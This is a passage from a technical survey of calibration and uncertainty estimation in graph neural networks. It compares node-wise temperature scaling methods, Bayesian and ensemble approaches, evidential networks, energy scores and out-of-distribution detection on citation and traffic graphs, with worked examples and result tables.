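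Another explanation is that averaging discards the number of neighbours that agree, as it did in GPN, so a network that averages may be underconfident when a node's neighbourhood is homophilic, meaning that its neighbours agree. In the simulated graphs of *HoTS* (2026), the best temperature fell as homophily rose (correlation −0.85 across eight levels), so more homophilic graphs needed a larger boost to their confidence.

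On CiteSeer, Li, Lu and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest for nodes with few neighbours, whereas the same reasoning predicts that nodes with many neighbours would be the most under-confident. They attribute this to a lack of incoming information. The weights in a GCN may also contribute. If a paper's only link is to a paper with 99 neighbours, the weights on itself and that neighbour are 0.50 and 0.07, which add up to 0.57, compared with 1.07 for paper B in the earlier example. Features of the same size therefore give the badly connected paper smaller logits.

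Zhuang and colleagues grouped nodes by degree (their number of neighbours) and found larger calibration errors for high-degree nodes on sparse graphs such as PubMed, and for low-degree nodes on dense graphs such as Photo. They measured these errors after an earlier method had adjusted the confidences, so the results reflect that method's shortcomings as well as how GNNs behave. Degree is useful to a calibrator, but it does not determine which way the correction should go.

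Some of the under-confidence may come from training rather than from the graph. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of it to the penalty on large weights in the last layer. A later section covers this penalty.

### A temperature for each node

Most calibration methods for GNNs keep the trained network fixed and fit a small extra model that gives each node $i$ its own temperature $T_i$. The calibrated probabilities are $\text{softmax}(z_i/T_i)$, where $z_i$ is the node's vector of logits. Since $T_i$ is positive, the predicted class does not change. The methods differ mainly in the information they use to set $T_i$.

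CaGCN, which Wang and colleagues introduced along with the under-confidence finding, uses a second GCN with two layers to compute a temperature for each node from the logits of all nodes. The softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, makes each temperature positive. Because the second GCN passes information along the edges, two nodes with the same logits can get different temperatures if their neighbours differ. The method minimises the NLL on held-out nodes plus a penalty that widens the gap between the two highest probabilities for correct predictions and narrows it for wrong ones.

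The design assumes that neighbouring nodes should have similar confidence. To support this, Wang and colleagues report that temperature scaling reduced the differences in confidence between neighbours on four citation networks. This is weak evidence, because raising most confidences towards 1 shrinks the differences between them whether or not the assumption is correct.

Hsu and colleagues built GATS (graph attention temperature scaling) around five factors that they linked to calibration error. Its temperature is

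$$T_i = T_0 + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{softplus}\Bigl(\omega\,\delta_i + \sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_j\,\tau_j^h\Bigr)$$

where the inner sum runs over the node and its neighbours, and $H = 8$ is the number of parallel versions that the method averages. Each term has a purpose:

- $T_0$ is the same for all nodes and corrects the general under-confidence.
- $\tau_j^h$ depends on node $j$'s logits, because predictions in a graph vary widely in how spread out they are. GATS sorts the logits first, so that only their pattern counts and not which class comes first.
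- $\delta_i$ is the node's confidence minus the average confidence of its neighbours. Nodes less confident than their neighbours tended to be worse calibrated.
- $\alpha_{ij}$ gives more weight to neighbours with similar logits, because nodes whose neighbours agreed with them had smaller errors.
- $\gamma_j$ takes one learned value for training nodes, another for their direct neighbours and 1 for the rest, because nodes near the training set were better calibrated.

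The evidence for the last three factors is weaker than it looks. Hsu and colleagues could not observe the calibration error of a single node, so they gave each node the error of its confidence bin, regardless of where the node was in the graph. Nodes near the training set may simply have higher confidence and so fall into bins with smaller errors. The method's ablation results are also mixed. Without the attention term, the ECE of a GCN rose from 4.43% to 4.95% on CiteSeer but barely changed on Cora, a smaller citation network (3.64% with the term and 3.63% without).

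SimCalib (Tang et al., 2024) also uses similarity between nodes. According to Huang, it adds homophily and a node's resemblance to a typical member of each class. Later comparisons often omit SimCalib, so it is less clear how it compares with the other methods.

GETS trains several GCNs, called experts, on different inputs: the logits, the node's features, its degree, or combinations of these. For each node, another model selects a few experts and takes a weighted sum of their outputs, so an expert that uses degree can get more weight where degree matters. Zhuang and colleagues report that GETS reduced ECE by at least 25% across ten data sets compared with earlier methods. They say the weighted sum preserves the predicted class, but Huang lists GETS among the methods that can change it.

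WATS sets each node's temperature from the structure of the graph, without using the predictions. It starts with the logarithm of each node's degree and spreads these values along the edges; three or four steps worked best. Each node gets a short list of numbers, called graph wavelet features, that describe how well connected its surroundings are at different distances. A small neural network turns each list into a temperature. In the example with 50 supported and 50 conflicting papers, WATS could separate the groups only if their patterns of links differed, while CaGCN and GATS could use the disagreement itself.

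The table gives a GCN's ECE in percent before calibration, with one temperature, and with the node-wise method. CaGCN's tests used 20 labels per class and 20 bins. GATS's tests used labels for 15% of the nodes, two thirds of them for training and one third for calibration, with 15 bins. WATS's tests used 20% of the nodes for training, 10% for calibration and 70% for testing, with 10 bins.

| Method | Data set | Before | One temperature | Node-wise |
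|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaGCN (2021) | Cora | 13.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| | PubMed | 5.9 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| | CoraFull | 19.9 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| GATS (2022) | Cora | 13.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| | PubMed | 7.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| | CoraFull | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| WATS (2025) | Cora | 22.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| | PubMed | 14.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| | CoraFull | 27.8 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

On Cora, a single temperature achieves over 90% of each method's improvement. For GATS and WATS, the remaining gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Node-wise methods help much more on CoraFull, a larger network with many more classes. The "before" figures for the same data set also differ, such as 6.5 and 27.8 for CoraFull, which shows how much calibration depends on how the GCN was trained.

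### How much the extra structure adds

Each of these results comes from the people who designed the method. Huang compared twelve calibrators on seven graphs, with a GCN and a GAT on each, but one of the methods compared, ISTS, is Huang's own. ISTS sets each node's temperature with a linear formula of twelve parameters. Its inputs include the node's confidence, the share of its neighbours with the same predicted class, its degree and its distance to the nearest training node. The table shows each method's average rank, where 1 would mean it was best on every test.

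| Method | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTS | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| GATS | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| WATS | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| One temperature | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| CaGCN | 9.5 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| GETS | 10.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

CaGCN and GETS did worse than a single temperature, although the papers that introduced them reported the opposite. The small calibration set is a likely reason. Only 5% of the nodes were available for calibration (134 on Cora), and GETS had about 140,000 parameters to fit. Huang also used a converted version of GETS without retuning it, so the ranking may understate how well GETS can perform. The comparison did not include SimCalib.

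The better methods gave modest gains. ISTS and WATS each lowered the NLL by about 1.8% on average compared with a single temperature. Huang then fixed the procedure in advance and tested the methods on three new graphs. ISTS ranked first on NLL, but its average rank on ECE was 8.2 out of 13, behind the single temperature at 7.0. On a heterophilic graph, no method changed the NLL by more than 0.7%. With fewer than about 100 calibration nodes, a single temperature did better than any node-wise method in the test. It is therefore the sensible default for a small graph, unless a node-wise method does better on held-out data.

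A better-calibrated network may be no better at distinguishing its errors from its correct predictions. In *Improving GNN Calibration with Discriminative Ability*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that existing calibrators barely improved the ROC-AUC of confidence on a co-author network, even when they greatly reduced ECE. With two classes, a single temperature cannot change the order of the confidences. Node-wise temperatures can, but Fang and colleagues found that the information used to set them differs little between correct and incorrect predictions. When they supplied the true share of same-class neighbours, which is unknown in practice, both ECE and ROC-AUC improved markedly.

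The four diabetes papers show how the available information can mislead. When paper D's feature was wrong, the network assigned all four papers to type 1. Paper C's prediction was wrong but matched its neighbours' predictions, so a calibrator that raises confidence when neighbours agree would have raised it here.

Fang and colleagues propose an extra signal for such cases. They rerun the trained network without any edges, so that each node's prediction depends only on its own features. Then, for each node, they check how much probability its neighbours' new predictions give to the class originally predicted for that node. The signal exposed an error on CiteSeer that signals from the ordinary predictions had missed. It would not have exposed the error on paper C, because the recorded features of both of C's neighbours point to type 1.

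### When neighbours are wrong together

Node-wise calibration treats each prediction separately, but message passing can make linked nodes wrong together. Suppose an investigator acts against a group of ten linked accounts only if the network has classified all of them correctly, and each prediction is right with probability 0.9. Even if the network's confidence in each prediction is perfectly calibrated, the chance that all ten are right is 0.35 if the errors are independent and 0.9 if they always occur together.

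Hsu, Shen and Cremers (2022), in *A Graph Is More Than Its Nodes*, propose an edge-wise ECE to detect this. It treats each edge between test nodes as one prediction, which is correct only if the predicted labels of both nodes are correct. They multiply the two nodes' confidences to get the edge's confidence, because a GCN gives no joint probability for the two labels.

In one of their examples, three nodes have the true classes white, blue and blue, and the network predicts blue for each with a confidence of 2/3. Two of the three predictions are right, so the node-wise ECE is zero. The confidence for every edge is 4/9. If the nodes form a chain in that order, one of the two edges is correct and the edge-wise ECE is 1/18. If a third edge closes the chain into a cycle, one of the three edges is correct and the edge-wise ECE is 1/9.

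They compared a GCN and a GAT with GMNN and EPFGNN, two networks that model the labels of neighbouring nodes jointly. On Cora, the joint models had lower node-wise and edge-wise ECE. On PubMed, GMNN had the lowest node-wise ECE, at 4.2% against 7.2% for the GCN, but its edge-wise ECE was 10.8%, against 3.3% for the GCN. Choosing a network for PubMed by node-wise ECE alone would therefore favour GMNN, even though its confidence about pairs of nodes is much less accurate than the GCN's.

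They also split the edges by whether the true labels at the two ends agree. Predictions tended to be under-confident on agreeing edges and over-confident on disagreeing ones. Even a perfect forecaster would show part of this pattern. If 10% of the edges in some group join different classes and nothing indicates which, the best forecast for each edge is that both ends share a class, with a confidence of 0.9, and this forecast is wrong on every disagreeing edge. The edge-wise ECE over all edges avoids this problem because it does not sort predictions by labels that were unavailable to the network.

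Node-wise temperatures cannot fully correct the confidence assigned to pairs of nodes. They adjust each node's class probabilities, but the confidence for an edge is still the product of its two nodes' confidences, which assumes that their errors are independent. Representing errors that occur together requires a model of the joint distribution, but such a model can also be badly calibrated, as GMNN's result on PubMed shows.

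## Estimating what the model has not learned

A network that is well calibrated on familiar papers may still be badly wrong about a new kind of paper. If the diabetes network is given a paper on kidney disease, the softmax still divides all the probability between type 1 and type 2, and one of them may get 95%. Detecting this problem requires estimating epistemic uncertainty. One approach is to produce several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. The other is to use a single network that also outputs an estimate of the evidence for each prediction.

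### Sampling many networks

A Bayesian GNN keeps a probability distribution over the weights $W$ instead of a single best value. As Chen and colleagues explain, Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution $P(W)$ with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give a posterior distribution, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over that posterior:

$$P(W\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D}\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad P(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int P(y\mid x,W)\,P(W\mid\mathcal{D})\,dW$$

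With few labels, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. Networks sampled from the posterior then tend to agree on nodes that resemble the labelled ones and may disagree elsewhere. The entropy difference defined earlier measures this disagreement. More labels narrow the posterior, so the disagreement shrinks, as epistemic uncertainty should.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. *Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simple distribution, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and fits its means and variances. *Monte Carlo dropout* takes less work. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time, so every pass through the network gives a slightly different prediction, and 100 passes serve as 100 samples.

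Some methods also treat the graph itself as uncertain. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive connection sampling, which makes each edge a random variable, so the samples also differ in which neighbours contribute. Stadler and colleagues object that most studies of such models measured accuracy but not the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

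Another weakness of dropout is that its variation depends on a rate that someone chose. Suppose the gap between two logits is 2 and comes from a single unit. With a dropout rate of one half, and the usual doubling of the outputs that remain, the gap is 0 in half of the passes and 4 in the other half. The probability is therefore either 0.50 or 0.98, and more labels that confirm the same weight would not narrow this spread. Meneghini and colleagues also note that uncertainty from dropout at a fixed rate need not vanish, however much data there is.

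### Why ensembles of GNNs barely disagree

A simpler method, the *deep ensemble*, trains the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and averages the predictions. In computer vision, the different starting weights are enough to make the networks' predictions differ usefully, and deep ensembles are the default method when there is enough compute for the extra training. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tests whether different starting weights also produce useful differences in GNNs.

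They began with PEMS, a road network on which the task is to fill in traffic speeds at places without a measurement. The nodes have no useful features, so the GNNs receive the known speeds as inputs. Each network $m$ predicts a mean speed $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $M$ networks and an average prediction $\mu$, the total variance at a node is

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

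The table compares five methods over ten runs. RMSE is the typical size of the error in speed, and NLL also penalises variances that are too small or too large. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 ± 0.00 | 16.4 |
| One GCN | 2.51 ± 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 ± 0.11 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian GCN | 1.32 ± 0.09 | 13.4 |
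| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 11.1 |

The method in the top row predicts the mean and variance of the training speeds everywhere, without using the roads. A single GCN predicts speeds more accurately but has a much worse NLL, because its variances are far too small. The members of an ensemble hardly differed in their predictions, even where they were wrong, so the ensemble could not fix this problem. Its uncertainty was low across the whole map and sometimes rose at the training nodes, where the speed is known.

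A Gaussian process directly specifies how closely the speeds at any two nodes should be related, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the measurements. It suits PEMS well, since speeds change smoothly along roads and there are no features to process. The Bayesian GCN's result is less convincing because its advantage over the constant prediction is smaller than the variation between its runs. It was also half as wide as the ordinary GCN, so the two are not strictly comparable.

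Vieira and colleagues then repeated the comparison on seven more data sets, choosing a standard architecture for each. In the regression rows of the table, ECE is twice the average gap between how often the true value should fall within the predicted ranges and how often it does. Doubling the average gap gives the regression ECE the same range as the classification ECE.

| Data set | Task | NLL, one network | NLL, five | ECE, one network | ECE, five |
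|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | node classification | 0.612 | 0.600 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| CiteSeer | node classification | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Tolokers2 | node classification | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| MolHIV | graph classification | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Artnetviews | node regression | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Chameleon | node regression | 0.868 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
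| QM9 (5% sample) | graph regression | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

Exponentiating the difference in NLL gives the factor by which the ensemble raises the likelihood of the true answers. This gain was below 1% on CiteSeer, Tolokers2 and MolHIV, and about 1% on Cora. Earlier papers on vision benchmarks report about 20%. In regression the typical gain was about 5%. The gain was largest on Chameleon, at roughly 14%, but it varied a lot between runs.

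The 20% yardstick is not equally fair to every data set. A perfect classifier has an NLL of zero, so the largest possible gain on MolHIV is a factor of $e^{0.115}$, or 12%. CiteSeer is a better test because a perfect classifier would gain about 150% there, but the ensemble gained almost nothing.

Most of the ensembles' small gains did not come from better uncertainty estimates. For the regression tasks, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's mean prediction with the variance of one randomly chosen member. On Artnetviews and QM9, this hybrid did almost as well as the full ensemble, so nearly all the improvement came from averaging the point predictions. In classification, the members gave the true class nearly the same probability. The best single networks came close to the ensemble's NLL. Ensembles of ten showed the same pattern as ensembles of five.

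Networks that all predict correctly should agree, but these networks still agreed when their error rose. In a test with distribution shift, the researchers trained them on nodes whose neighbours rarely link to one another and tested them on nodes whose neighbours often do. On Artnetviews, the share of the variation that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, yet its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%.

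The ensemble members make similar predictions even though training does not always give them the same weights. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which suggests that the members arrive at their predictions in different ways. Vieira and colleagues call this agreement *epistemic collapse* and link it to message passing, which makes the predictions of neighbouring nodes similar.

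Their argument uses the *Dirichlet energy* of a set of predictions $f$, which is the sum of squared differences across edges, $\mathcal{E}(f)=\sum_{(i,j)}(f_i-f_j)^2$. If every member fits the labelled nodes exactly, the variance between members, added up over all nodes, satisfies

$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}$$

where $\rho$ is a limit on the members' average energy, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that any predictions can have while fitting the labels. The number $\lambda_U$ is larger when the unlabelled nodes are better connected to the labelled ones. (It is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, the degree matrix minus the adjacency matrix, restricted to the unlabelled nodes.) The full theorem also covers members that fit the labels only approximately.

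Four traffic sensors are in a row, and the two at the ends have known readings of 0 and 3. The smoothest predictions that fit these readings are 0, 1, 2, 3, with an energy of 3, and $\lambda_U$ is 1. If one network predicts 0, 1.5, 2.5, 3 and another predicts 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3, each has an energy of 3.5. This is 0.5 above the minimum, so the bound allows a total variance of 0.5, which equals the total variance of their predictions. If the energy limit $\rho$ were 3, all members would have to make the same predictions. If only the first sensor had a reading, $\lambda_U$ would fall to 0.20, and the same 0.5 of energy above the minimum would allow a total variance of about 2.5.

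The bound explains why members with smooth predictions can disagree only a little, but it does not show that GNNs must be so smooth. An earlier result shows that the energy of a GCN's representations shrinks with each layer if its weights are small enough, which depends on training. The theorem applies only to node-level tasks, so it does not explain the agreement on MolHIV and QM9. It suggests that members could disagree more on heterophilic graphs, where good predictions have to change across edges. Chameleon, which is heterophilic, had the largest gain of the seven data sets, but one graph is weak evidence.

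Vieira and colleagues suggest that users of standard ensembles may get most of the benefit by training several networks and keeping only the one that does best on held-out data, which takes a fifth of the compute to run. Methods that deliberately create diversity, such as G-ΔUQ (covered in a later section), may do better.

### Evidence from a single network

An evidential network outputs a non-negative number $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes, as if it had seen that many examples of the class in similar circumstances. Adding one to each number gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVINET*, describe two measures of uncertainty that come from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. With a starting count of one per class, *vacuity* measures how little evidence there is, and *dissonance*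 measures how far the evidence conflicts:

$$\text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{K+\sum_k e_k}, \qquad \text{dissonance} = \sum_i b_i\,\frac{\sum_{j\ne i} b_j\left(1-\frac{|b_i-b_j|}{b_i+b_j}\right)}{\sum_{j\ne i} b_j}$$

where $b_k = e_k/(K+\sum_j e_j)$ is the share of the total count that comes from evidence for class $k$.

Suppose a network with three classes outputs evidence of 8, 1 and 1. The Dirichlet parameters are 9, 2 and 2, so the expected probabilities are 9/13, 2/13 and 2/13, and the vacuity is 3/13. If the evidence is 0 for all three classes, the parameters are all 1, every set of class probabilities is equally plausible, and the vacuity is 1. The table adds a case with conflicting evidence, and its last column gives the entropy difference.

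| Evidence | Expected probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.69, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Guan and colleagues use high vacuity to detect nodes from unknown classes and high dissonance to detect likely misclassifications. Detecting unknown classes this way only works if the network outputs little evidence for unfamiliar nodes. Training on labelled nodes does not ensure that, because none of those nodes is unfamiliar.

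S-BGCN-K, an evidential network that also uses dropout, uses the graph's structure to estimate what it has not learned. During training, a penalty pulls each node's evidence towards a count of the labelled nodes around it, weighted by closeness. A node far from every label should therefore get little evidence. Guan and colleagues argue that this method is still overconfident, partly because it fixes the starting count in advance. EVINET instead learns the starting count from a representation of "none of the known classes", which it builds from the known classes' representations.

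GPN, the graph posterior network from the earlier discussion of conflicting neighbours, relies on the features. An ordinary neural network first compresses each node's features into a short vector $z$. For each class $c$, a normalising flow (a model whose probability density one can calculate exactly) then estimates how densely the training nodes of that class fill the region around $z$. The evidence for the class is proportional to this density:

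$$\beta_c = N\,P(z\mid c)\,P(c)$$

where $N$ is a fixed budget of counts and $P(c)$ is the frequency of the class. A probability density must integrate to 1, so raising it around the training nodes lowers it elsewhere. Nodes unlike those in training therefore get little evidence without any examples of unfamiliar nodes.

GPN then spreads the counts over the graph with *personalised PageRank*. Each node's new counts are a weighted sum of the counts at all nodes, including its own. The weight of a node's counts is the chance that a random walk from the receiving node ends there. At each step, the walk stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise moves at random to one of the current node's neighbours or stays where it is. For two papers linked only to each other, the walk ends where it began with probability 0.55 and at the other paper with probability 0.45. If one paper has familiar features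 and counts of 95 and 5, and the other has strange features and no counts, then after spreading the familiar paper has about 52 and 3, and the strange one has about 43 and 2.

The strange paper gains evidence from its neighbour and the familiar paper loses some. Stadler and colleagues intended this, since one of their axioms is that a node with more certain features should make its neighbours more certain. This exchange of evidence also means that a node with strange features can look well supported if it links to ordinary nodes, as fraudsters' accounts often do.

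*Energy scores* require no special training. The energy of a node with logits $z_k$ is

$$E = -\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and high energy suggests an unfamiliar node. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, while the energy also depends on their size. Logits of 0 and 0 and logits of 5 and 5 both give a 50/50 prediction, but the energies are −0.69 and −5.69. In the example of the diabetes papers, the energy is −2.82 for D, −1.39 for A and −0.69 for E, the paper with no citations and a feature of zero. The ranking is sensible, but the score misses the error in D's feature. That error changes paper C's logits from −1.63 and 1.63 to 1.63 and −1.63, so the prediction flips while the energy stays at −1.67.

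GNNSafe adapts energy to graphs by repeatedly blending each node's energy with the average of its neighbours' energies, on the assumption that unfamiliar nodes link to one another. GEBM also works on an already trained network. According to Woodley and colleagues, it combines energies measured at several scales of the graph, from the single node to wider neighbourhoods. It also adjusts the energy to correspond to a proper probability density.

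### Whether the uncertainty shrinks as the graph grows

If these scores measure what a model has not learned, they should fall as it learns more. This is hard to test on graphs because a larger graph does not always carry more information about the same thing. Suppose graphs of $n$ nodes are generated by linking each pair with probability $10/n$, so that nodes have about 10 neighbours at any graph size. Deleting half the nodes of a 1,000-node graph at random leaves the rest with about 5 neighbours each, whereas nodes in a newly generated 500-node graph have about 10. The newly generated graph is therefore not a partial view of the larger one, and any difference in uncertainty between them could be due to the different linking probability.

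Meneghini and colleagues therefore require a *projective* process, in which cutting a large graph down to fewer nodes gives the same distribution as generating the smaller graph directly. They used two such processes. In one, every node has a hidden position between 0 and 1, and two nodes at positions $u$ and $v$ link with probability $e^{-15|u-v|}$. In the other, nodes belong to seven blocks, with many links within a block and few between blocks. In both, a node's position determines the probabilities of its seven possible classes. They generated graphs of 10,000 nodes and took the first 500, 910, 1,657, 3,017 and 5,493 nodes as the smaller versions. They labelled 5% of the nodes for training, from 25 in the smallest graphs to 500 in the largest, and repeated the procedure 20 times for each process.

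They call a method consistent if its average epistemic uncertainty falls as the graph grows and its predictions close in on the best possible ones. Before running the experiment, they proved that GPN and its relatives fail this test. GPN's training objective is the expected cross-entropy minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, where someone chooses the number $\lambda$. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the parameters that minimise this objective are

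$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p_k}{\lambda}$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. The total count is then $K + 1/\lambda$. For a network with three classes, it is 103 if $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1,003 if $\lambda = 0.001$, regardless of the number of nodes. The reason is that the objective scores each node's distribution separately and then averages over nodes. More nodes make the average more precise, but do not change which distribution minimises it. For two equally likely classes, the epistemic uncertainty at the optimum is 0.040 if $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.0005 if $\lambda = 0.001$, although the data are the same.

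S-BGCN-K is a partial exception. Its penalty counts nearby labelled nodes, so the target evidence can grow with the graph. However, the prediction it settles on depends on how quickly a labelled node's contribution to the count falls with distance, and someone has to choose that rate too. Dropout also adds variation that may never disappear.

The experiment agreed with the theory. As the graphs with hidden positions grew twentyfold, the epistemic uncertainty of GPN, linear opinion pooling and CUQ-GNN (a version of GPN that runs a GNN before estimating the densities) stayed roughly constant. The epistemic uncertainty of S-BGCN-K fell but remained well above zero. In the dispute about conflicting neighbours, Damke and Hüllermeier defended linear opinion pooling by arguing that conflict between neighbours is reducible when neighbourhoods grow. In this experiment, the average number of neighbours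 rose from 62 to 1,245, but the method's epistemic uncertainty did not fall.

Standard ensembles of ten networks showed no consistent fall either. Meneghini and colleagues argue that random starting weights capture only the variation from training, and not the variation from having observed one particular graph. They therefore propose *graph bootstrap ensembles*, which train each network on a resampled version of the graph:

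- For each node $i$, find the 20 most similar nodes.
- Estimate the probability of an edge between $i$ and $j$ as the share of those 20 that link to $j$, and average this with the estimate in the other direction.
- Draw every edge at random with its estimated probability, keeping all features and labels.
- Repeat this to get 25 graphs, and train four networks from different starting weights on each.

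On the graphs with hidden positions, the epistemic uncertainty of these ensembles fell by 94% for a GCN, 91% for APPNP (which spreads an ordinary network's predictions by personalised PageRank) and 61% for a GAT. On the graphs with blocks, it fell by 94% for the GCN, 92% for APPNP and 34% for the GAT. The GAT's uncertainty on these graphs rose again after an intermediate size.

These reductions are large, but the researchers used the hidden positions to find similar nodes, which is impossible on real data. Because a node's class also depends on its position, this may have given the bootstrap ensembles information that the standard ones lacked. On the graphs with hidden positions, APPNP's accuracy was 0.95 with the bootstrap and 0.81 without it. Some of the fall in uncertainty may therefore come from cleaner graphs rather than from better estimates of what the networks have not learned.

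Falling uncertainty is also only half of the definition of consistency. To check the other half, Meneghini and colleagues measured the distance between the predictions of the bootstrap ensembles and those from fresh graphs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both sets of predictions were approaching the best possible ones, this distance should have shrunk towards zero. It stayed at about 0.21 for the GCN from 500 to 10,000 nodes, and rose from 0.45 to 0.62 for the GAT.

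Papers in PubMed, a real citation graph, have only 4.5 neighbours on average, so the 20 most similar papers are a poor guide to a paper's citations. When Meneghini and colleagues resampled PubMed, judging similarity by shared neighbours, homophily fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and the graph broke into about 1,300 separate pieces. They do not claim that bootstrap ensembles are consistent on real data. Standard benchmarks cannot show whether they are, because each is a single graph with no known process for generating more like it.

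### What detecting unfamiliar nodes measures

Researchers have usually judged epistemic uncertainty by *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which tests whether a score is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Meneghini and colleagues ran three such tests on PubMed. In one, they withheld some classes from training and tried to detect nodes from those classes. In the others, they replaced the features of 100 test nodes with random zeros and ones or with Gaussian noise. The table gives the ROC-AUC of the aleatoric score and then of the epistemic score.

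| Method | Withheld classes | Zeros and ones | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
| Linear opinion pooling | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.77 |
| CUQ-GNN with a GCN | 0.72 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.95 |
| S-BGCN-K | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Ensemble of ten GCNs | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.38 |
| Bootstrap ensemble of GCNs | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.06 / 0.78 |

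OOD detection does not seem to measure epistemic uncertainty, because the epistemic score does not always beat the aleatoric score at it. Among the nine evidential models that Meneghini and colleagues tested, the epistemic score did better in all nine when the OOD data was Gaussian noise, in four when it was zeros and ones, and in only three when it was withheld classes.

S-BGCN-K's results depend heavily on the choice of test. With Gaussian noise, its epistemic score separated the altered nodes perfectly, while its aleatoric score ranked almost all of them as more certain than ordinary nodes. This is probably because Gaussian noise produces much larger feature values than real papers have, so each pass of the network gives very confident predictions, but these contradict the predictions from other passes. With zeros and ones instead of Gaussian noise, the same model's epistemic score was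 well below 0.5.

Performance in detection also does not track performance in the growth test. GPN's epistemic uncertainty did not depend on the size of the graph, yet it was the best of these six epistemic scores at recognising withheld classes. The bootstrap ensemble of GCNs, whose score fell most in the growth test, reached only 0.57 at recognising them. The resampling distorted PubMed, which may explain part of this. Even so, a score can detect withheld classes well without measuring how much the model could still learn, and that may be enough for someone who only wants to flag unusual nodes.

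Detection also depends heavily on homophily. Fuchsgruber and colleagues explain why with an equation for the information about a node's label $Y$ in its representation $Z^l$ at layer $l$, which Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, summarise as

$$I(Y;Z^{l+1}) = I(Y;Z^{l}) - \Delta_- + \Delta_+$$

A later layer in an ordinary network can only lose information about the label, but each layer in a GNN both loses some ($\Delta_-$) and gains some from nodes one step further away ($\Delta_+$). On a homophilic graph, the gain is mostly redundant because the new nodes resemble the old ones. On a heterophilic graph, the gain can be large, and averaging then mixes the new information with what the node already had. The last layer alone may therefore lack information that earlier layers held, so Fuchsgruber and colleagues recommend estimating uncertainty from all the layers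 together.

Tolloso and Bacciu follow this advice in CredalLJ, which joins the representations from every layer and outputs a range of probabilities for each class, called a *credal set*. Suppose it gives type 1 a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The highest entropy in that range is 0.69 (at 0.5) and the lowest is 0.33 (at 0.9). The lowest entropy is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between the two, 0.37, is the epistemic uncertainty.

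Woodley and colleagues get a similar range from a *random-set* network, which can give probability to groups of classes as well as to single classes. If it gives 0.5 to type 1, 0.1 to type 2 and 0.4 to "type 1 or type 2", the probability of type 1 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the width of 0.4 is the epistemic uncertainty. In training, however, the ideal output gives all the probability to the single correct class, so any remaining width comes from the network's imperfect fit, not from being trained when to be unsure.

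The table shows how well each method recognised withheld classes in the tests by Woodley and colleagues, which include earlier results from Tolloso and Bacciu. Patents, ArXiv and Chameleon are heterophilic, while Coauthor and Cora are homophilic. Where a method has two scores, the first is for aleatoric uncertainty (total uncertainty for the random-set network) and the second is for epistemic uncertainty.

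| Method | Patents | ArXiv | Chameleon | Coauthor | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| GNNSafe | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| GEBM | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
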